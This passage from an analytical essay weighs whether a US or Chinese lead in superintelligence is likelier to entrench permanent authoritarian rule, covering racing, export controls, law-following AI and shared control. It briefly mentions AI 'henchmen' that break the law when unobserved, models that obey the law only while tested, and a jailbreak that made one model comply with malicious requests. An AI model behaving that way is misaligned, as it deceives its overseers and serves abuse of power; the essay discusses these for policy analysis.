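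| President who still faces courts and elections | Anyone | Yes, if officials and soldiers enforce it | His successor, Congress or the courts |
| President after a successful coup | Those he is willing to hear | No | Only he can, or whoever inherits the system |
| Head of a company that has taken power | Staff and advisers, while he still needs them | Only if co-owners or directors keep a veto over the system | The same people, if they still have access |

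Moral reflection fares better under a committee than under a president after a coup, although neither answers to voters. The outcome depends mainly on whether anyone besides the ruler retains some control over the system, and that protection could weaken gradually under any controller. For example, a company leader might at first want his staff's moral advice but stop asking for it once machines had replaced them.

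### Halting philosophy

The methods that would keep an AI regime loyal to its founder's aims could also prevent it from learning. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that these methods would block changes that come from reflection as well as accidental changes, but they hope many institutions would want to be open to reflection.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests, for example, giving a fresh copy of the original system a faithful summary of what a more experienced copy now wants. If the fresh copy is sure that this breaks a rule it never wanted broken, the regime can conclude that the experienced copy has drifted. The same test would have asked Newton the slave captain of 1750 to judge Newton the abolitionist of 1788, and the captain might well have decided that something had corrupted the older man. The test can show that values have changed, but not whether they have improved. The paper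 also lists doubt about the institution's original principles among the warning signs a regime might look for in its systems, although in people that kind of doubt is often how reflection starts.

A regime that feared value drift enough could ban the thinking that leads to it. It could design simple AI systems to recognise troublesome arguments and steer its other systems away from them and, if powerful enough, stop everyone else from studying such ideas too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that even an incoherent set of values could last this way, since nobody would be allowed to discover the incoherence. They present this as an extreme possibility and hope it would be rare.

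The Chinese Communist Party has already tried to restrict moral discussion on a small scale. In 2013, Chinese university lecturers reported being told not to discuss seven subjects, including universal values and the party's past mistakes. Students could still read and think about them. If AI systems did the country's thinking, an effective ban would have to cover those systems. A regime could inspect and reset them, so such a ban might work very well.

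If moral reflection halted, a new wrong on the scale of slavery could go unnoticed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that advanced AI systems might matter morally, and that if they do, constantly resetting and testing them could be a catastrophe. Enslaved people ran away, broke tools and wrote books about their lives, and this is how others came to know that the slaveholders were lying. Engineers would have built the regime's AI workers never to resist, so if those workers could suffer, that kind of evidence would be missing, and only someone free to ask the question would be likely to find out.

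### Would careful thinkers agree?

How much it matters who controls the superintelligence depends on whether people who reflect carefully reach the same moral conclusions. Some philosophers, called moral realists, think there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If they are right, and if careful thought tends to find those truths, any ruler who kept reflecting well would end up near them, much as rival laboratories arrive at the same mass for the electron.

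*AGI and Lock-in* treats such convergence as possible, even from very different starting points. Besides realism, it mentions "evidential cooperation in large worlds", the idea that a vast enough universe contains many distant beings who reason as we do. Someone who helps to promote their values can take that as a sign that they are promoting his. If all of them reasoned this way, they might settle on a similar compromise. If either kind of convergence is real, only regimes that refused to think certain things through could rule lastingly in the service of odd values.

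If moral reflection does not lead different people to the same conclusions, the outcome depends on who does the reflecting. After reflection, a General Secretary might still want a disciplined nation under one party, while a company founder might want as much invention as possible. Their conclusions could also depend on the order in which the superintelligence presented the arguments or on which of their own traits they wished to strengthen, so the engineers who designed the procedure would also influence the outcome.

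There is little evidence on whether moral reflection leads people to the same conclusions. In a 2020 survey of about 1,800 mostly English-speaking philosophers, 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and 26 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. But they divided almost evenly among the three main theories of what makes actions right.

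The historian Christopher Brown argues in an interview with 80,000 Hours that lasting moral campaigning against slavery began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, although many societies had kept slaves and some people had questioned the practice. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several independent movements. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he traces the timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath, which changed British politics and values.

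Suppose there were 20 large slaveholding societies, each with a 25 per cent chance of producing an abolition movement. The chance of seeing no more than one movement would be about 2 per cent. If each society had a 10 per cent chance, it would be about 39 per cent. Brown's single case therefore makes it unlikely that abolition was bound to happen everywhere, but it is consistent with societies occasionally reaching it. Most of those societies also lacked printing presses and widespread literacy, so their failure to produce a movement is weak evidence of what people would conclude under much better conditions. It is stronger evidence of what they would conclude under a ruler who kept them in bad conditions.

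A ruler who was unsure whether moral reflection would lead everyone to the same answer would have reason to let other people keep reflecting. If it would, he would lose little by letting them, and they might find his errors sooner. If it would not, his own conclusion would have no better claim than theirs. This argument would not persuade a ruler who cared only about getting his own way.

### The risk of fixing democracy in place

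Supporters of democracy might want to use a superintelligence to protect it permanently, for example by building systems that refuse any order to cancel an election. This would guard against all three kinds of ruler. But a forum essay on AI and democracy points out that it could also rule out any better form of government that people might discover. If the systems were built to resist tampering, their designers also could not correct their own mistakes later.

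The United States came close to entrenching slavery by constitutional amendment. In March 1861, hoping to prevent civil war, Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any future amendment from giving it power over slavery in the states. Several states ratified it, but the war made it moot. Had it been adopted, a machine that enforced the constitution perfectly might have kept slavery legal for as long as it ran. Today's democracies may also have moral blind spots, since animals and future generations cannot vote.

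Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could be good to make an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. MacAskill similarly accepts the paradox that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. A superintelligence could protect people's rights to argue, leave and replace their rulers, without protecting any particular law or moral view. Somebody would still have to decide who counts as a voter, a question the British parliament and the American founders got wrong.

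## Is it worse if the Chinese party-state leads than if the United States does?

The Chinese party already controls the army, the police and the courts, while an American president or company leader would have to take control of them from people who could resist. Permanent authoritarian rule is therefore probably more likely if China leads in superintelligence than if the United States does. But arguments about which would be worse often confuse three questions: how likely a country's lead is to end in permanent rule, how much of the future's value such rule would destroy, and how much a policy such as banning chip sales changes which country leads. Even if permanent Chinese rule would be terrible, supporting a race could be wrong if racing made little difference to who won.

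### The case for an American lead

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner makes the most forceful case that a Chinese lead would be worse. He thinks it could end in a dictatorship, perhaps over much of the world, that nobody could remove. He denies that his argument depends on American values being better. He wants freedom and democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and he thinks societies correct their mistakes through experiment and competition. On this argument, which resembles Mill's defence of dissent, even a kind dictator would be dangerous because nobody could correct his mistakes.

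This is an argument against any dictatorship, including an American one. Aschenbrenner writes that whoever holds superintelligence will feel a "terrible temptation" to crush opposition, and he hopes that the wisdom of the American founders will prevail. That hope is the weakest part of his case, because the checks the founders designed depend on officials and soldiers whom an obedient superintelligence could replace.

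He also argues that a lead would give the United States time to work on safety. With a two-year lead, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead, but with a two-month lead it would almost certainly press on. Once China could no longer win, he would offer it a deal in which the United States promised not to interfere in China's affairs and shared the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, while China accepted rules on safety and the spread of weapons. The deal would leave the party in power, possibly with better tools for staying there, so even a complete American victory on these terms might stop permanent one-party rule from spreading without ending it in China.

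Amodei ranks the possible threats by their access to AI, their existing political power and their history of repression. The CCP comes first because no other government combines advanced AI, autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state. He adds that the Chinese people would be its most likely victims. Democracies with strong AI come second. They have safeguards that normally stop armies and spies from turning on citizens, but a government might bypass those safeguards because AI tools need so few operators. He compares democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres come third, because they could seize the machines and the AI running on them but couldn't develop better AI. AI companies come last.

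The ranking has no numbers, so the CCP could be ten times as dangerous as the democracies or only slightly more. It also combines how likely each group is to abuse AI with how bad the abuse would be. But it is less one-sided than it may look, since Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a democratic government could entrench itself with a drone army that obeyed unlawful orders. He wants courts and legislatures to oversee such weapons.

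His plan for an American lead also differs from Aschenbrenner's. He wants democracies to weaken autocracies from inside and limit their use of AI for repression. He says autocracy may become an unacceptable form of government, as feudalism became unworkable after the Industrial Revolution. Unlike Aschenbrenner's deal, this plan might prevent permanent one-party rule in China, but it would also give the party a much stronger reason to race or to sabotage American AI.

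Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025, and that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round its restrictions, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese developers take fewer precautions against criminals and terrorists. They have little bearing on permanent rule, which would depend on whether the models obeyed the party.

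### Does it matter who has control?

The forum essay that warned against locking in democracy also argues that it hardly matters which country builds superintelligence first, because control of it leads to dictatorship by default, even if engineers have solved alignment.

Suppose DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built the first superintelligence and the head of the project decided to seize power. The head could refuse an order from Congress to hand over the system, and the superintelligence would defeat any troops the president sent to capture the data centres. Democracy would then survive only if the head of the project allowed it to.

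The essay allows for two exceptions. AI might improve slowly and spread so widely that no new system could overpower all the copies of the previous one. Or developers might build a superintelligence that protected democracy and refused orders to violate people's rights. To make that reliable, the law would probably have to require it, and require developers to open their training process to inspection, before they became powerful enough to ignore the law.

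The argument shows what a controller could do, but not what he is likely to do. Under the uncertainty definition of lock-in, a president who could cancel elections but almost certainly wouldn't has not locked anything in. The DARPA example also leaves out the other people who could retrain the system or switch it off. It assumes that one system is far stronger than all others, while several American companies now have models of similar strength. These objections would be much weaker if a single project pulled far ahead. The essay is a good reason to raise one's estimate of the danger from an American lead, but it doesn't show that an American lead is as dangerous as a Chinese one.

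One dictatorship could also be worse than another. If the AI obeyed its controller, as this scenario assumes, the controller's character would matter more than any past ruler's.

### Is the preference for America justified?

A writer who is neither American nor Chinese started the forum discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* by asking whether anyone had justified the assumption that AI aligned with the American government would be better than AI aligned with the Chinese one. The most persuasive replies argue that permanent rule is less likely if the United States leads. American journalists, courts and campaigners are better placed to expose an accident or a plot. Voters can also change the government every few years, so the country has several chances to change course before anything becomes permanent. One commenter thinks that if AI upended people's incomes, even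 the United States might turn quickly to some form of socialism, just as China turned to markets after Mao.

The replies in China's favour are mostly about how well people would live. One commenter expects the party to share the wealth from AI more equally than a country dominated by billionaires would. Another answers that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism" and has preferred subsidising strategic industries to helping households spend more. Present policies are a weak guide to how either government would treat its people once it had superintelligence, because both still need their workers today.

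People in countries such as Nigeria or Chile can't vote in either the United States or China, so they have reason to ask whether a Chinese lead would be worse for them. Some commenters think an all-powerful America might be more inclined to impose its values on foreigners, because Americans see those values as right for everybody, while China might leave foreigners alone. The historical record doesn't support such a simple contrast. The United States did not try to conquer the world during its nuclear monopoly, but in the 1950s it helped to overthrow the governments of Iran and Guatemala. China has never had an advantage that would test its restraint in the same way.

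Asian and Western values may differ less than people assume. One commenter cites a 2011 study in which Christian Welzel compared surveys from 87 countries. Japanese respondents supported personal freedom, equality and democracy more than American or British ones did, and the gap between Asia and the West disappeared once Welzel accounted for differences in education and access to information. This weakens the claim that Chinese people are culturally unsuited to freedom, but public opinion would matter little if the superintelligence obeyed only the General Secretary.

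The commenter who cites Welzel also says that people who prefer an American lead should have to prove their case. That is reasonable when acting on the preference is dangerous. If nobody could tell which lead was worse, changing who led would have no known benefit, so even a small extra risk from racing would be too much. This would be a reason to avoid a race, but not to help China win one.

### Is racing itself the greater danger?

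To test the assumptions behind the race, Katzke and Futerman (2024) suppose in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act mainly to survive. China would then have reason to attack an American project before it was finished, perhaps by hacking or bombing data centres, because the completed system could make China's nuclear weapons useless.

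Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a Chinese attack on its project. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing either. America might keep its project secret, which is unlikely for something that needs enormous data centres. Or China might believe that it could still win, which would mean a close race with no time to spare for safety. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because the two-year lead that would give America time to be careful would also give China a strong motive to attack. Aschenbrenner himself expects a large incentive to disable rival data centres. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict, but the game is weak evidence of what governments would do because its players risk nothing.

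They also warn that racing makes it harder to keep control of the system. An advantage that nobody could match would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to develop safeguards. Solving alignment would largely remove this danger, but governments have to decide whether to race before they know whether engineers have solved it. The last danger is that the winning government, or a few people in it, could use the system against its own citizens.

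A commenter in the forum discussion imagines a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if America leads and a 22 per cent chance if China does. With those figures, raising America's chance of leading from 70 to 80 per cent would lower the overall risk by only 0.7 percentage points. If the effort raised the risk by more than 0.7 points whichever country led, it would do more harm than good.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back, but only if the other does too. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. On these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same.

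That threshold depends heavily on how much a country gains by racing alone. If the lone racer got 9 instead of 2, a country would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would not race. If the lone racer got more than 10, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner expects something close to that because he thinks a country that fell a few months behind might never catch up. Katzke and Futerman expect the winner to face war, loss of control or dictatorship at home. Leaders who thought these dangers were small would see little reason to trust each other.

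A government might also race when humanity would be better off if it didn't. In another example from Katzke and Futerman, building superintelligence gives the United States a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, while holding back gives a 20 per cent chance that China builds one. A government that cares only about its own survival counts these outcomes as equally bad and goes ahead. But if losing control meant extinction, all of that 20 per cent meant Chinese domination, and domination were less than half as bad as extinction, holding back would be the smaller risk. The physicist Arthur Compton made a similar comparison about the first atomic test, which some feared might destroy the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind.

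### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the three quantities combine. Suppose permanent authoritarian rule follows a Chinese lead 50 per cent of the time and an American lead 15 per cent of the time, and that it destroys 0.8 of the future's value either way. The expected loss is 0.40 under a Chinese lead and 0.12 under an American one. If America has a 70 per cent chance of leading, the overall expected loss is 0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.40, or 0.204. A policy that raised that chance to 80 per cent would reduce the loss by 0.028, to 0.176.

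Suppose the policy also makes a total catastrophe, such as human extinction, more likely. The future would on average already have lost 0.176 of its value, so a catastrophe would destroy the remaining 0.824. This added risk would outweigh the 0.028 of value the policy preserves if it exceeded 0.028 ÷ 0.824, or about 3.4 percentage points.

| What changes | Loss if China leads | Loss if America leads | Saving from the policy | Added catastrophe risk that cancels it |
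|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.028 | 3.4 points |
| Permanent rule 80% likely if China leads | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.052 | 6.7 points |
| Permanent rule 30% likely if America leads | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.016 | 2.2 points |
| Permanent rule 50% likely if America leads | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent Chinese rule only half as bad | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.9 points |
| Policy raises America's chance to 90% | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.056 | 6.6 points |
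| Policy raises America's chance to only 72% | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.006 | 0.7 points |

Whether a Chinese lead is worse depends mostly on how likely an American lead is to end in permanent authoritarian rule. If that chance reached 50 per cent, as the forum essay's argument might suggest, the two leads would be equally bad. The severity of permanent rule is less likely to reverse the answer. With the other numbers unchanged, a Chinese lead would be better only if permanent rule by the party were less than a third as bad as permanent rule by an American dictator. Hopeful accounts of life under the party don't support that, since they mostly rely on abundance and a secure ruler, which an American dictatorship could also have.

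Whether racing is worthwhile depends mainly on how much it raises America's chance of leading. The policy in the last row raises that chance by only two percentage points, so even if a Chinese lead were certain to destroy all the future's value, the policy would justify adding only about 2.8 points of catastrophe risk.

America's chance of leading may already be well above 70 per cent, which would leave less to gain from policies that raise it. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. A policy that raised America's chance from 90 to 95 per cent would bring no net benefit if it also added about 1.6 percentage points of catastrophe risk. But America could still lose its lead. In the worse of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Chinese firms catch up with or overtake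 American ones because Washington leaves loopholes in its export controls, though Anthropic would profit if those loopholes were closed.

Policies also differ in how much danger they add. Refusing to sell chips to China slows it down without forcing American companies to hurry. A crash programme is riskier because it would probably make both countries rush. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended one modelled on the Manhattan Project. Someone could therefore believe everything Amodei says about the CCP, support export controls and still oppose a crash programme.

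### A longer or shorter gap

Governments seldom face a choice between two countries like the one in the example. One commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* suggests a more realistic choice is between China getting AGI 3 to 6 months after the United States and getting it 6 to 12 months after. Even Anthropic objects to the word "race", because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

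If China will have its own superintelligence within a year either way, a longer gap makes little difference to permanent rule inside China. Suppose that neither country can conquer the other, that permanent rule in China is 50 per cent likely, and that it would destroy 0.8 of the value of the future for the 17 per cent of humanity who live there. The expected loss would be about 0.07 whether the gap was three months or twelve. The larger loss of 0.40 is plausible only if a Chinese lead would spoil the future for nearly everyone.

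A longer American lead could still matter in other ways. America might use the time to test its systems or strengthen its defences, although a leader who feared losing the lead might do neither. If the lead were long enough, America might prevent China from getting a superintelligence at all, but trying could start a war. A longer lead would also give an American president or company head exclusive access to the best AI for longer, which would make a coup easier.

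### A country and its present government

The answer depends partly on whom an American superintelligence would obey. A commenter points out that it could be loyal to the Trump administration, the Constitution, the leaders of Google or OpenAI, or roughly the average opinion of the English-language internet. Permanent rule is much more likely with some of these than with others.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei base their preference largely on American institutions, which have outlasted every president so far. But a superintelligence that obeyed the president would take orders from whoever held the office when it arrived, so the 15 per cent in the example could be an average of very different risks. Suppose the chance of permanent rule were 30 per cent under a president who wanted to keep power and 5 per cent under one who didn't, and the first kind had a 40 per cent chance of being in office. The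 average would be 15 per cent, but the risk under the actual president would be either 30 or 5 per cent.

Anthropic expects transformative AI to arrive by 2028, before Trump's second term ends in January 2029. One commenter argues that earlier administrations might have kept to democratic habits out of inertia, while Trump's deliberately weakens the limits on its power. Another says the best argument for America is that voters will replace Trump with someone much more ethical. But voters might choose someone worse, and a better successor would help only if Trump leaves on time and hasn't already given a superintelligence orders that the successor can't undo.

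The Chinese party-state is also more than its current leader, and Xi's successor might differ from him as much as Deng did from Mao. But if the party chose badly, Chinese citizens could not vote the new leader out.

Racing to build superintelligence two years sooner may therefore change who is president when it arrives, as well as which country leads. In the example, that could double the American risk to 30 per cent or reduce it to 5 per cent, even if the country's institutions stayed the same. Superintelligence could also arrive before an election in which voters might have chosen who would control it.

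## What would make permanent rule less likely, whoever leads?

Nobody knows which country will lead in superintelligence, or who will govern that country when it does. The most valuable safeguards would therefore restrain both a General Secretary and an American ruler, but most proposals would restrain only one.

### Chip export controls

Advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, and American companies design the best ones. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China, mainly by requiring licences. If the controls work, Chinese developers train weaker models, run fewer copies of them and reach superintelligence later.

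Chip export controls make permanent rule less likely only if they keep China behind and an American lead is less likely than a Chinese one to lead to it. The controls have probably helped to keep China short of chips, since the United States has about 16 times its AI computing power, but Chinese models trail American ones by only about half a year.

Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to limit this by requiring suppliers to get a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100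 chips. The largest training clusters have more than 100 times as many. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from many unconnected data centres, because the rule adds up computing only across linked sites. That would work better for running finished models than for training a large new one.

The rule also applies beyond China. Exporters need licences for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved buyers. This is relevant to Amodei's worry about undemocratic countries that host large data centres.

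American policy is inconsistent, though. Washington had earlier allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. In November Trump suggested that the more advanced Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, once they were no longer the best, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. That delay would matter much more if superintelligence arrived by 2028 than if it arrived in 2040.

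The controls would also do little to protect people already living under the party. Reading 20,000 tokens a day from everyone in China works out to about 324 million tokens a second. If one chip running a small model could read 10,000 tokens a second, that would take about 32,000 chips, and Chinese firms already have many times that number.

The controls also don't cap how many chips one American company may own, and chips that Chinese firms can't buy are available to American ones. Companies with American headquarters don't need the new licence for the five countries, although Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says they must report monthly. Export controls therefore work only against Beijing, and by lengthening an American lead they could make an American ruler's task slightly easier.

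### AI that puts the law above its user

A different approach is to change which orders AI systems will obey. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents, systems that can do computer work as well as a human expert, should serve their users but refuse to break the law for them. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever it benefits their principal and they expect to get away with it. If a president ordered the arrest of an opposition leader without legal grounds, a henchman would work out how to do it quietly, while a law-following agent would refuse but still carry out the president's lawful policies.

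O'Keefe and colleagues use the example of a prison to explain why it matters most in government that AI systems obey the law. A warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Under American law, the prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the relevant law applies only to a "person". The threat of prison or disgrace would not deter the system either. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require government agencies to test a system's respect for the law before using it. Courts could also cancel orders that came from an AI henchman.

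Such a system would restore some of the protection that an American government has when its officials can refuse orders. But that protection depends on who writes, interprets and changes the law. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The police had arrested many Communist members or driven them into hiding, and Nazi paramilitaries stood in the chamber. A machine that followed German law would have had to decide whether that vote was valid, and if it decided that it was, the law would have required it to obey Hitler.

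A leader could also get around legal limits on AI more slowly, by changing how courts interpret the law. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) includes the suggestion that a system could judge whether an act is legal by predicting how courts would rule. A president who filled the courts with allies, as Hugo Chávez did, would then change the behaviour of every such system at once. Workshop participants also worried that machines might enforce old rules far more strictly than any legislator intended.

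*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that laws written for people may be inadequate for acts that are harmless when a person does them but harmful at superhuman speed or scale. For example, an AI tax inspector that follows the law might be willing to audit all the president's opponents, as long as each audit was lawful.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, makes two further objections. A system that follows the letter of the law will find loopholes, while one that follows its spirit has to make the moral judgements that legal rules were supposed to replace. Models may also obey the law only while someone is testing them. Engineers who had solved alignment could rule out this pretence, but they would still have to choose between letter and spirit.

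Someone also has to be able to correct the system. If the president could order engineers to retrain it, the law would not protect anyone from him. But if nobody could retrain it, a mistake would be permanent. For example, a system that misread election law might refuse to recognise the rightful winner, and no court could correct it. One compromise is to have several independent bodies approve changes jointly. The table assumes five such bodies, each with a 10 per cent chance of siding with a would-be ruler and a 90 per cent chance of approving a needed correction.

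| Bodies that must agree | Chance that a would-be ruler gets his change | Chance that a needed correction goes through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | Almost 100% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring approval from three of five bodies protects well against both dangers, but only if the bodies fail independently. A president whose party controls Congress and who has appointed most of the judges might get all the approvals he wants by winning one argument.

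### Could the party-state adopt it?

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law is a more legitimate guide for AI than a company's own values because, in a republic, elected representatives make it and independent judges interpret it. That argument does not apply to China. Article 35 of China's constitution promises freedom of speech, assembly and demonstration, so an AI that followed the text would have to protect protesters. But the party controls the standing committee of the national legislature, which has the power to interpret the constitution. In 2017 the country's chief justice, Zhou Qiang, told judges to resist the "erroneous" Western idea of judicial independence.

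The party could adopt law-following AI without its leaders giving up any power. In 2018, the legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the president's term limit. The change was legally valid, so a law-following system would have accepted it.

Law-following AI could still restrain local officials in China. A county official who wanted to seize a farmer's land or have a prisoner beaten would be asking the system to break Chinese law, and Beijing might welcome a machine that refused. This would make local government less abusive and central rule more secure. Law-following AI therefore offers almost no protection against a General Secretary, but it is a safeguard against an American ruler, and a strong one only while courts and legislators remain independent.

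### Sharing control

Other proposals divide control of powerful AI among people who can check one another.

| Proposal | Effect on a General Secretary | Effect on an American ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent developers | Small, because all of them answer to the party | Gives rivals and opponents comparable AI |
| Equal access for Congress, courts and states | None, because China has no independent branches | Helps others to notice and resist a plot |
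| Outside auditors | Small, because the party would choose them | Could expose a secret loyalty, but might have to pass an openly loyal system |
| Joint international project | Removes sole control, if he agrees to join | Removes sole control, if he agrees to join |
| Verified agreement to slow down | Buys time | Buys time |

Equal access to AI is probably the cheapest safeguard. Congress could require that its own researchers, the federal courts and the state governments get any model the White House uses on the same day the White House does. Each could then use the model to check what a new emergency order allowed, or whether a military contract concealed a change in who commanded the army's robots. Equal access would have to be in place early, because it would not stop a robot army that had already acted.

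The two measures that could bind both countries need their governments to agree. In 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous work on atomic energy. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. Countries negotiating a joint AI project would have the same dispute over who gives up what first, and the country in the lead would have the most to lose.

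A joint project might also protect governments from each other without protecting citizens from their governments. If Washington and Beijing each held a veto, neither could use the system to conquer the other, but the easiest bargain for their leaders would leave each of them free to use it at home. And if one person ever gained control of the project, no rival would remain outside it. Caplan's fear of world government applies here, as does the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution backed by most great powers could last an extremely long time.

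An agreement to slow down would need verification, because each side would suspect the other of cheating. O'Keefe and colleagues note that AI hardware is easier to govern than AI's other inputs, because inspectors can detect and count chips and few companies make them. Manufacturers might even build chips that run only approved systems. History suggests that inspections matter. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years.

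But AI would be harder to inspect than missiles. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a country needs, and inspectors could not tell whom a finished system obeyed by measuring how much computing a site used. China would not fit American locks to its own chips. The locks would also create a new kind of power, because whoever held the keys might be able to switch off everyone else's AI. A verified slowdown would restrain both countries while it lasted, but it would lower the risk of permanent rule only if people used the time to build other safeguards.

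### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. The American side calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the next round was due in November and that both leaders wanted AI to remain under human control.

The US-China plan is modest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that both sides expected to compare methods for testing models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected each government to warn the other if, for example, an AI agent broke into the other country's computers or accidentally shut down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy,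 said that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most that relations allowed.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the chip rule took effect. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the rule that week. Beijing wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, while Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*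 (2026).

The most relevant outcome is a reported agreement between the two leaders that humans should always take part in military decisions and that AI should not act alone in major military actions. Bessent described it afterwards, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). It goes further than a 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi, which concerned only the use of nuclear weapons. However, the new agreement has no published text or inspections, and Bessent's description is broader than the Chinese one, in which Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control.

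Human control is also a weak safeguard against permanent rule. A dictator who personally commanded a robot army would satisfy the promise as Bessent described it, since a human would be deciding. General Xu's refusal at Tiananmen mattered because he was someone other than the ruler. To help citizens, a promise would have to specify how many people must approve the use of force and guarantee that some of them are free to refuse. Neither government has proposed this. The dialogue might prevent an accidental war or an uncontrolled race, but so far it has not limited either leader's power at home.

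### Amodei's limits on democracies

Amodei wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like the autocracies they oppose. He thinks two of his four tools of AI autocracy, mass surveillance and mass propaganda, should be banned outright when aimed at a country's own people. The other two, autonomous weapons and strategic advice, have legitimate uses in defending a democracy, so he asks for great care and strong oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. His main fear is that too few people would control a drone army.

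He doesn't think existing law is enough. He argues that it would probably be constitutional for the American government to record every conversation held in public. Until now nobody could have listened to all those recordings, but AI could use them to work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support a new civil liberties law or even a constitutional amendment. Either would give a law-following system more grounds to refuse, because it can refuse only what the law forbids.

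A ban would be hard to draft and harder to enforce. American agencies already buy commercial data about people, including phone locations, so they could get much of what they want without recording anybody. Governments also run legitimate public information campaigns, and officials would disagree about where propaganda begins. The limits on weapons are weaker, because "great care" can mean almost anything in an emergency. Above all, a president would be judging his own compliance unless Congress, the courts or the engineers could see what the systems were doing. Anthropic could not see this in its dispute with the Pentagon.

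Amodei hopes that democracies, once they accept limits themselves, could build an international taboo against AI-enabled repression. He suggests that the worst uses of surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons might count as crimes against humanity.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which suggests that taboos can work. But a government can read its citizens' messages in secret, while a nuclear explosion is impossible to hide. Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons in 2013, and international investigators blamed it for a sarin attack in 2017. Neither the United States nor China belongs to the International Criminal Court, so their leaders, who matter most here, would be difficult to prosecute for a new crime. The party would also see the taboo as an attack on its rule, particularly since Amodei suggests that autocracy itself may become unacceptable, and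 this could make Beijing less willing to agree to inspections.

The taboo would probably work best on governments that import their surveillance systems, because suppliers could refuse to sell to them. It could also bring shame on a democracy that broke its own rules. China could ignore it if it made its own chips and models. Limits in a democracy's own law are therefore mainly a safeguard against an American ruler, and they would have to be in force before that ruler had a robot army.

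### Wider access and misuse

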